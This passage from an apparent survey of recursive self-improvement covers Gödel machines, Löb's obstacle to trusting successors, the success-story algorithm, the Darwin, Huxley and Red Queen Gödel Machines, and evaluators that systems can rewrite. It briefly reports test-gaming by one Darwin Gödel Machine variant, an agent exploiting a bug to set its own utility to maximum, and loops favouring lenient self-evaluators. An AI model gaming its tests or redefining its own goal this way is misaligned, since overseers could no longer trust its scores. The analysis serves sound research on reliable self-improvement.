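Sunehag also points out that progress can speed up while each advance takes more work. Suppose each improvement takes 50 per cent more work than the last, but the work done per month doubles between improvements. Each improvement will then take a quarter less time than the one before, even without any recursive gain. Something similar has happened outside AI. Sunehag cites Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

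Whether the work per improvement is falling also depends on whose work is counted. When AI agents take over programming and experiments, an improvement may require fewer human hours but so much more computation that the total work rises. If a shortage of researchers had been holding the laboratory back, its progress will still speed up.

### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a further condition, which is disputed. They argue that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement without human help only if it can simulate its own workings and use the results to choose its changes. They call this ability introspection, meaning a kind of computation that does not imply the system is conscious.

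Zhang and colleagues begin with von Neumann's critical size, below which machines can build only simpler machines. Von Neumann designed a machine that could reproduce itself. It had one part that built things from blueprints, one that copied blueprints, one that controlled the other two, and a blueprint of all three. The machine built a duplicate of itself and gave it a copy of the blueprint. Zhang and colleagues think this self-description lifts a machine above the critical size, and they look for its equivalent in self-improvement.

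Zhang and colleagues base self-modification on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits the program accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to its own code. That program can output another of the same kind, and so on. They conjecture that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with such an architecture.

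Kleene's theorem shows that a self-examining program can exist, but it does not rule out other routes to improvement. To address this, Zhang and colleagues add a second result, that any self-contained program able to direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself. But improver gain does not require a system to be self-contained or able to change every part of itself. An agent could become better at improving its harness while its weights stayed fixed and unexamined.

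The main objection is that recursion doesn't have to happen inside a single AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers can share the work of recursive improvement, as long as each cycle's results add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise takes the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. On this view, a laboratory could improve its models recursively even if none of them could simulate itself.

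Automation alone would not make a model introspective, though a defender could reply that the conjecture concerns improvement without human help, which excludes most laboratories. If a fully automated laboratory stored its own source code, ran modified copies and compared their scores, the laboratory as a whole would be able to examine the system. Even the coding agent can copy its own folder and test the copy on 100 bugs. Zhang and colleagues extend their requirement to a model's weights only when the bare model is the thing being improved, so much of the dispute depends on what counts as part of the system.

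Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the threshold would not guarantee rising performance. Their judgement that current language models fall short is based on how those models are built and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They cite loops that stopped improving after a few rounds as a sign that current systems are below the threshold. But those loops also had unreliable feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that training on AI-generated data can degrade even a system with a perfect model of itself. A better test would compare two systems with the same evaluator and budget, only one of which could simulate its own changes before making them.

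## How self-rewriting systems decide which changes to keep

A system that can simulate or test changes to itself still needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. The rule sets how much evidence a change needs and whether the system takes into account how one change affects its ability to find the next. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, makes a change only after proving that it will help. The success-story algorithm, an older method, makes changes first and undoes them if reward does not come in faster afterwards. Recent coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on benchmark scores.

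### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine runs once, for T time steps, and starts with two programs that share its computing time. The first, a problem solver, acts on the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The second, a proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole system, including itself.

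The standard of improvement is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t to the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the state of the machine, including all its software, and Env is the state of the environment. The reward at time t is r(t), and E_μ is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The designer doesn't have to know μ but must supply a set of candidates for it. The machine could use the time it spends searching for proofs to get reward instead, so the utility function also counts the time lost to deliberation.

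A proof needs premises, and the designer writes them into the starting software as six groups of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state.
- Reward axioms give the costs of computing and acting, and specify which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
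- Initial-state axioms describe what the machine's memory contains at the start, including its own code.
- Utility axioms state the goal, u.

The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs. It gives each program an initial probability, higher for shorter programs, and running time in proportion to that probability. In phase i it runs every program whose probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. These programs can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, so they cannot add an invalid step.

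Each candidate rewrite is itself a program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. A single bit, *switchbit*, controls whether it runs. The searcher is looking for a proof of the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

In words, running the rewrite at time t₁ gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When the searcher finds a proof of this, the machine checks that t₁ has not already passed, sets the bit to 1 and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may then replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

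### What the optimality theorem covers

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of keeping the old software for now, including the value of any better rewrite it might find later as it goes on searching. Suppose that a machine's expected total reward is 80 if it never changes, 100 if it makes a certain rewrite now, and 120 if it waits, because it is likely to find something better soon. The target theorem is then false for that rewrite, so the machine waits. It would make a rewrite worth 130 if it could prove the theorem for that one.

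Under Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is only a few lines long because the target theorem already contains this comparison.

The same comparison covers later self-changes. A rewrite that speeds up the problem solver but damages the proof searcher fails the comparison if the lost improvements would have brought more reward than the added speed. A better improver therefore counts only for the extra reward it leads to. Schmidhuber concludes that learning, learning to learn and so on don't need separate levels, because one proof covers them all.

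The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its final program will be the best possible. "Optimal" is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the starting proof searcher. Recursive improvement is also not a goal in itself. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that most rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. The deletion would count as self-improvement by the stated standard, but the machine would make no further improvements after it.

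People supply the utility function, the axioms, the hardware and both starting programs. The machine can later change nearly all of the software. It can add to its axioms or replace them with theorems that follow from them. It can also change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. The machine might improve its hardware too. For example, if it had a life of 100 years, it might prove that using ten of them to build a faster computer would raise its total reward.

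### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Some rewrites may therefore be helpful without any proof that they are, and a Gödel machine has to ignore them even with unlimited time. This does not worry Schmidhuber, since people could not do much about such rewrites either. But people often adopt changes without a proof, as in the coding agent's trial on 100 bugs.

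A more practical problem is that nobody knows how to write proofs about the changes that matter in current systems. To prove that the rule about running tests helps the coding agent, the machine would have to derive how billions of weights respond to a new instruction and what bugs users will send next year. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible without restrictive assumptions about the system. They note that even adding tools doesn't always help an agent, since a testing tool built for one setup may confuse an agent that works in another.

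The axioms about the environment are risky too. If they allow almost anything to happen, the machine can prove very little about its future reward. Allowing fewer possibilities makes proofs easier but may rule out the real environment. The machine could then have a valid proof that a rewrite helps under its axioms, even if the rewrite doesn't help in practice.

Finding a proof may also take far too long even when one exists. Schmidhuber shows that the starting searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof-finding program, but the constant is about 1/P, where P is that program's starting probability. For a program of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 10, P is 10⁻²⁰. The search could then need 10²⁰ steps to run one step of that program, or more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

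Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher and can compare utilities without calculating them. It may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time it takes to install the change, without knowing the exact reward. He also describes a machine whose starting method needs a very long setup, in a world where pressing a lever always gives a reward. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the setup and press the lever. Both examples work because the relevant part of the world is simple and completely described. Fixing bugs with a language model doesn't meet those conditions, and the machine would still need to find its first few proofs with the slow searcher.

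### Trusting a successor's proofs

A system that acts on proofs has another difficulty when it builds a successor that also acts on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* entry describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. If all of them reason from the same axioms, the first agent can't justify trusting the later ones by proving that whatever they conclude will be true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out such a proof.

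Let Σ be a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write Prov(X) for "X has a proof in Σ", and Σ ⊢ X for "Σ proves X". The theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives it, is:

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X.

So Σ can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

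1. Suppose that Σ proves "if X is provable, then X".
2. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X".
3. If L had a proof, Σ could check it and so prove "L is provable". Together with L, that would give a proof of X. Σ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then X is provable".
4. Combining this with step 1, Σ proves "if L is provable, then X".
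5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so Σ has proved L. It can therefore also prove "L is provable", and X follows.

Let X be the false statement 0 = 1. If Σ is consistent, it can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Suppose that agent A wants to install a successor, B, which has the same axioms and acts only after proving that an action is safe. A does not yet know which actions B will consider. It could try to argue that B's actions will be safe because B will have proved them safe, but that inference requires the missing rule. A could check each of B's proofs as it arrived, but then B could not work without A. A could also prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last.

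*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that approving a successor in advance is harder than approving a single action, because the agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem, since it can't even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound. One remedy is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code, which would give up the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite everything.

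The problem also affects systems that aren't built on arithmetic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers base their models of agents on several standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show when such agents would preserve their properties in their successors, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Löb's theorem therefore rules out one way of justifying trust in a successor, but not every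 way. For example, an engineer can test a new coding agent on held-out bugs without proving that the agent's reasoning is sound.

Some Gödel machine rewrites also avoid the difficulty. The benefit of pressing the lever, for example, does not depend on proofs the machine might find later. Replacing the proof searcher is harder, because the benefit of a new searcher depends on the changes it will make, and the machine may need to rely on proofs that have not been found yet. The optimality theorem describes what follows if the machine proves that such a replacement is useful, but does not guarantee that the machine can prove it.

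### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an earlier rule that needs no proofs. The learner changes itself freely, then undoes the changes that were not followed by a higher rate of reward.

The learner has a policy, a set of adjustable values that determine what it is likely to do next. Some of its actions change the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a store from which it can remove only the most recent item. From time to time, it runs a check and adds a tag to the stack, recording the time and the total reward so far.

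At each check, the learner compares its average reward per step since the latest tag with its average since the previous tag, or since it started running if there is no previous tag. If the average since the latest tag is higher, it keeps the changes and adds a new tag. Otherwise, it restores the old values, removes the latest tag and repeats the comparison with the remaining tags.

In this invented example, the learner checks itself every 100 steps. It makes change A after the first check, B after the second and C after the third.

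| Time of check | Total reward | Rate since start | Rate since A | Rate since B | Rate since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | | | | Add first tag, make A |
| 200 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.200 | | | Keep A, make B |
| 300 | 55 | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.250 | | Keep A and B, make C |
| 400 | 65 | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 0.100 | Undo C and B, keep A |

At time 400, the rate since C (0.100) is lower than the rate since B (0.175), so the learner undoes C. It then undoes B as well, because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A (0.183). The rate since A is higher than the rate since the learner started, so it keeps A.

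The surviving changes always satisfy what Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving tags, then

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

At time 300 in the example, this reads 0.183 < 0.225 < 0.250.

In the example, B may well have been a good change. The learner earned 0.25 per step over the next 100 steps, and the slump began only after C. But the rule counts everything that happened after B, including the damage C did, and by the time the learner has removed C, it has no record of how B would have done alone. The learner could make the same change again later and get a different result.

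Counting all the reward that follows a change also has an advantage. If A earned no extra reward itself but made the learner better at finding B, the reward from B would count towards A. Schmidhuber and colleagues chose this measure so that the learner would keep early changes that made later learning more useful, which is close to rewarding a better improver. But the measure is not a swap test, because it never compares two improvers from the same starting point. If the environment had started giving more reward at time 100 for reasons unrelated to A, A would have received credit for that too.

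One of the learners in the 1997 paper shows how such changes can affect the search for later solutions. It searches for programs that solve a series of problems and, like the Gödel machine's starting proof searcher, gives each program running time in proportion to its probability. After it solves a problem, it makes the successful program's instructions more probable. It raises each instruction's probability from p to p + γ(1 − p), where γ is a learning rate, and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives by 1 − γ.

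With ten equally likely instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of each successful instruction rises from 0.1 to 0.28. A program of five such instructions becomes about 170 times more likely, so the search will reach it much sooner if the next problem has a similar solution. A program of the same length with a different instruction in every position becomes about a third as likely as before. The adjustment therefore speeds up the search on related problems but slows it on unrelated ones, and the success-story algorithm can undo it if rewards slow down. Schmidhuber and colleagues report large savings in search time on a series of increasingly complex environments that the learner could only partly observe.

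In a second version, the learner's policy consists of many simple instructions, including some that change the policy itself, so the learner can also revise how it learns. The rule for undoing changes stays fixed, but the learner can influence when it is applied.

Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that either version finds the best policy or keeps improving at any particular speed. In a random environment, no lasting change is justified, and a learner that never changes satisfies the criterion trivially. Schmidhuber later judged the Gödel machine to be much more powerful in theory, because it can require a proof that a change is the best available. The success-story algorithm has a weaker guarantee, but it needs only a clock, a record of rewards and a way to undo changes.

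### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Designers of recent self-editing agents also rely on observation instead of proof, but they can test a new version many times on the same tasks. Gödel Agent, for example, uses a language model and rewrites parts of its own program while running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine, released by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, adds a growing population of agents.

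It starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools. One runs commands and the other views and edits whole files. In the main experiments, the loop ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each:

1. The loop chooses a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a feature to add.
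3. The parent receives this proposal as if it were an ordinary programming task, and edits its own code to carry it out. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, to show that it can still edit code. If it passes this stage, it attempts a further 50. On SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real Python projects, a child that solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents goes on to a total of 200.
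5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The loop discards the rest.

A low score therefore makes a working agent less likely to become a parent but doesn't remove it. An agent's chance of selection rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls as it has more working children, but it never reaches zero. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's weight might be its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children would have a weight of 0.10, and one that scores 30 per cent and has one child would have a weight of 0.15. The weaker agent would be more likely to become a parent because the loop has tried fewer changes to it.

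Zhang and colleagues give low-scoring agents this second chance because a change may become useful only after another change is made. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, because they scored below their parents.

The rule assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues expect this because editing an agent is itself a coding task. If so, one score can measure both abilities. *Hyperagents* (2026) complicates the claim slightly by pointing out that people designed the step that produces the editing instructions, and the agent cannot change it.

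### Scores, transfer and cost

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. Choosing the best of 80 agents can inflate a score on 200 tasks by several points through luck, but not by 30.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used to guide selection. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, which included many tasks that had not been used in selection. The agents scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points. The 50-task scores had therefore overstated the improvement, though more than two-thirds of the original 24-point gain remained.

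The agents made sensible changes to their harness, adding ways to view particular lines of a file and replace short passages. The starting agent had to view or replace the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. Better editing tools can help without more computation, but making several attempts requires more, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

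Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other models and on other benchmarks. One agent had developed on SWE-bench with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, and the starting agent scored 19.0. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which the loop had not used in that run, the SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 14.2 for the starting agent. The agent that had developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the starting agent's 20.0.

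The Polyglot agent's improvements barely carried over to other models. The agent had developed with o3-mini solving the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3 per cent, against 32.0 for the starting agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8, against 35.6. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of just over one point are weak support. The changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

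One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant fees for commercial models. The best agent it produced performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source systems of the time. It is unclear whether a longer run would have closed that gap. High scores are also not always deserved, as one variant of the system gamed its test.

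### What the ablations compare

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. Zhang and colleagues tried three.

In the first comparison, the loop still produced and tested new agents, but the starting agent made all the edits for the whole run. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off well below those of the full system. This comparison bears most directly on recursion because it tests whether later agents are better than the first at producing changes. It falls short of a swap test, though, because the two runs soon had different archives of parent agents.

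The second ablation removed the archive. Each round built on the most recent agent that could still edit code, so a bad change stayed in every later version unless another edit repaired it. Without the archive, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The third variant kept the archive but always chose the highest scorer as the parent. It reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 50.0 and 38.0 per cent for the full system. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for exploring weaker agents. However, the Polyglot difference is only four tasks out of 50, which could easily arise by chance between two runs.

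### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

If weaker agents sometimes lead to better descendants, it might help to judge potential parents by their descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) do this by giving each agent credit for the results of its whole clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants.

For an agent a, let S be the number of tasks that the agents in its clade have solved and F the number they have failed. The clade's score is S/(S + F). The following example is invented, with each agent attempting 60 tasks:

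| | Own result | First child | Second child | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (42%) |
| Agent Y | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

If agent X scores higher than agent Y but Y's children have done better than X's, a loop that selects parents by their own scores would choose X. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Y, because it selects parents based on how well their children do.

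The system chooses an agent by Thompson sampling. For each agent's clade (the agent and its descendants), it draws a random estimate of the success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. This is not always the agent with the highest pooled score, which may rest on only a few tests. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being picked. The system narrows these ranges as its budget runs out, so it explores less and relies more on the results it already has.

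The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating a child agent from testing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent through a batch of tests straight away, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, its successor, can assign one task at a time to whichever agent looks most worth testing. It creates a new agent when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the archive can hold about 55 agents.

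The loop also accounts for uncertainty when it makes the final choice, ranking agents by a chosen percentile of the plausible range for their success rate. With a low percentile, an agent that has solved 80 of 100 tasks ranks above one that has solved 9 of 10, because the second record could more easily be luck.

### Why an agent's own score predicts poorly

Wang and colleagues tested how well different scores predict an agent's value as an ancestor. After each run, they recorded the best average score that any descendant of each agent had achieved, then calculated how strongly this correlated with the score the method had used to choose parents.

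On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the pooled score had a correlation of 0.778, compared with 0.444 for the score used by SICA, the coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues, and 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's score. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.626 for the pooled score, 0.274 for SICA's and 0.383 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, the pooled score's lead on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444 for SICA's score and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

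The weak correlation has several plausible explanations. One is that a score from only 60 tasks is noisy, and pooling a clade's results reduces that noise. Another is that fixing a bug in somebody else's project is a different task from redesigning a coding agent, even though both involve editing code. A complicated change might also raise an agent's score but make its code harder for its descendants to improve than a simpler agent's code.

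The comparison favours the pooled score in one respect, because that score draws on descendants' results and the other scores do not. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the pooled score, to avoid using the outcome to predict itself. The remaining branches may still reveal much about an agent's potential. But a new agent has no descendants, so the loop has to let it produce some before the pooled score can add anything to the agent's own results.

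Wang and colleagues define an agent's true clade value as the expected performance of the final agent that its clade will produce. They prove that a loop with access to this value could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-modification uses one unit of it. These assumptions remove much of what makes the original machine impractical. The real loop only estimates the clade value, so it lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee.

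In a direct comparison, all three methods started from the same agent, used the same language models and had a limit of 800 task attempts:

| | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

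The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, a lead far too small to show that its way of choosing parents is better. It also used much less processor time, but part of that reduction comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which would help other methods too.

A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for unsolvable tasks. The agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent over 8,000 task attempts. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out the tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, using the same language model. The final agent was therefore about as good as the human-designed one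 on tasks the loop had not used, but it had improved less on those tasks than on the ones that guided the loop.

### What each system can edit

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | What happens to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Its problem solver, proof searcher, axioms and utility function | Its basic hardware operations and clock | The machine makes it only after proving that it beats waiting |
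| Success-story algorithm | Its policy, which can include its way of learning and the timing of checks | The source of reward and the rule for undoing changes | It stays while the reward rate since the change remains higher than before |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agent code, including prompts, tools and working methods | The language model's weights, the benchmark, the step that produces editing instructions, and the rules for the archive and for selecting parents | It stays in the archive if the new agent works, and the agent's score affects how often later rounds build on it |
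| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its agent code, including prompts, tools and working methods | The language model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for testing and selecting agents | The pooled score of the agent and its descendants affects how often later rounds build on it |

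## Systems that change their own evaluators

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines rewrite their own agent code, but they can't change the benchmark that scores the result. Some other systems can change their evaluators too. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found 14 such systems among 90 studies whose authors call their systems recursively self-improving. For eight of the 14, the studies reported no fixed outside reference for those changes.

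A system can change its evaluator without changing its standard. If the standard is "fix more bugs", replacing weak tests with thorough ones changes only the evaluator. But if the system starts to reward fast programs instead of correct ones, the standard has changed. The two are harder to separate when nobody has written the standard down. In a system that writes scientific papers, for example, a good paper is in practice whatever the reviewing model accepts.

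### The dispute over fixed benchmarks

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed benchmark limits how far a self-improving system can improve. No benchmark can directly score a new paper or a new proof. Benchmarks for other tasks stop being useful once every version of the system gets nearly full marks, or once the system learns to exploit their faults. Iacob and colleagues believe that AI systems will have to evolve their benchmarks automatically to get past this limit.

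The objection is that a score measures nothing if the system can redefine it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) supports this by defining, for any way of behaving, a utility function that gives full marks whenever the latest action fits that behaviour. For example, a coding agent that submits empty patches would score 100 per cent under the standard "submit empty patches". A system that can choose any standard can therefore get a perfect score without changing what it does.

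Both arguments go too far in their simplest form. A fixed standard doesn't have to limit a system to human ability. The rules for winning at chess stayed the same while chess programs became far stronger than any person. But a fixed set of 100 bugs can't be used to compare two agents that fix all of them, and an evaluator that perfectly matches human grades will repeat the graders' mistakes. The objection is stronger against a system that can adopt any standard than against one that has to justify each new evaluator by a measure it can't change.

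### When a rational agent would change its own goal

Everitt and colleagues study an idealised agent that can replace its own utility function at any time. At each step it chooses an action in the world and the utility function that its next version will use. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, and later utility counts for less. If γ is the discount factor, the agent values a future as

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

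In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Its designer wants it to find good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 regardless of what happens.

Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing and that γ = 0.9. A constant utility of x per step is worth x/(1 − γ), or 10x, so continuing to play is worth 6. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and might earn only 0.1 per step by the original measure.

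| How the agent values the change | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the new utility function | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| By the current one, assuming that it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Has no preference, so it may change it |
| By the current one, predicting that it will play badly | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. Only the agent in the last row does both. Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which judges changes this way will not choose to modify its utility function. His proof showed that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves its goal unchanged, while Everitt and colleagues define agents for which essentially the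 same is true of every best policy.

The result doesn't require designers to punish self-modification, which would discourage useful changes, such as one that speeds up the agent's computation and leaves its behaviour almost the same. The result also doesn't establish that the current utility function is a good one. An agent whose designers chose a bad goal would protect it just as firmly.

A similar choice arises in the selection rules of current improvement loops, although these loops don't calculate expected utility over their whole future. If a loop scores each candidate with the candidate's own evaluator and keeps the one with the highest score, a candidate with a lenient evaluator will win, much as the agent in the first row prefers the goal that is easiest to satisfy. A loop avoids this by accepting a new evaluator only if it does better on a measure that the loop can't edit.

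### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. These models write answers, grade their own answers and then train on the grades. The same weights produce the answers and the grades, so each round of training also changes the evaluator. Later researchers extended the idea with meta-rewarding models, which also judge their own judgements.

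These methods are attractive because people don't have to grade each new answer, but training can reinforce a judge's bias toward its own output. Iacob and colleagues note that this bias persists even when that output is worse than the alternative.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

Iacob and colleagues released the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which says that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system searches like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each entry in its archive is a workspace containing several agents. Some do the tasks, others grade the results, and a meta-agent edits the workspace, including its own instructions. The code that schedules the work and records the scores stays fixed.

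The search runs in epochs:

1. The loop freezes one evaluator, which grades the task agents' work for the whole epoch.
2. The search continues to produce new workspaces, some with altered evaluators. These challengers grade a fixed set of items that already have labels. For papers, the labels are past decisions to accept or reject. For proofs, they are human grades. For code on the DeepSWE benchmark, they record whether a patch passed its tests.
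3. At the end of the epoch, the loop compares the challengers with the frozen evaluator. It uses a cautious estimate of each one's score, so that a challenger can't win on a handful of lucky grades. The frozen evaluator wins ties.
4. If a challenger wins, the loop erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores that came from other sources, such as tests.
5. The loop freezes the winner and begins the next epoch.

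The evaluators changed substantially over these rounds. The proof grader started with an instruction to choose one of four labels, with no guidance on how to choose. An early edit added instructions to list the key steps of a solution, check that the proof established each one, and be strict about large claims without proof. A later edit added an instruction to give credit to correct proofs that differed from the reference solution.

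Erasing the old reviewer's scores prevents the loop from mixing grades from different evaluators. Suppose a coding agent has passed the tests on 30 of 50 tasks and the old reviewer has accepted 45 of its 50 patches. When a new reviewer takes over, the loop keeps the test results and deletes the 45 acceptances. The new reviewer may then accept only 25 of the same patches, a drop that comes entirely from the change of reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new reviewer took over, so the stricter reviewer had little influence on the search.

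Regrading old work could take a lot of compute, so the loop regrades an agent's stored outputs only when the search returns to that agent. It also doubles the interval between checkpoints, which limits a run of B evaluations to at most 2B regrades, even if the loop regrades everything at every checkpoint. For the 12,288 evaluations in most of the main experiments, that limit is 24,576. Regrading everything after each evaluation could take about 75 million regrades.

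### What the fixed labels guarantee

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's score on all the fixed labels. If the loop could measure Q exactly, every replacement would raise Q. With N equally weighted labels, there could be at most N replacements, because each new evaluator would have to get at least one more label right than the one before it.

In practice, the loop estimates Q from a sample. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then

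Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

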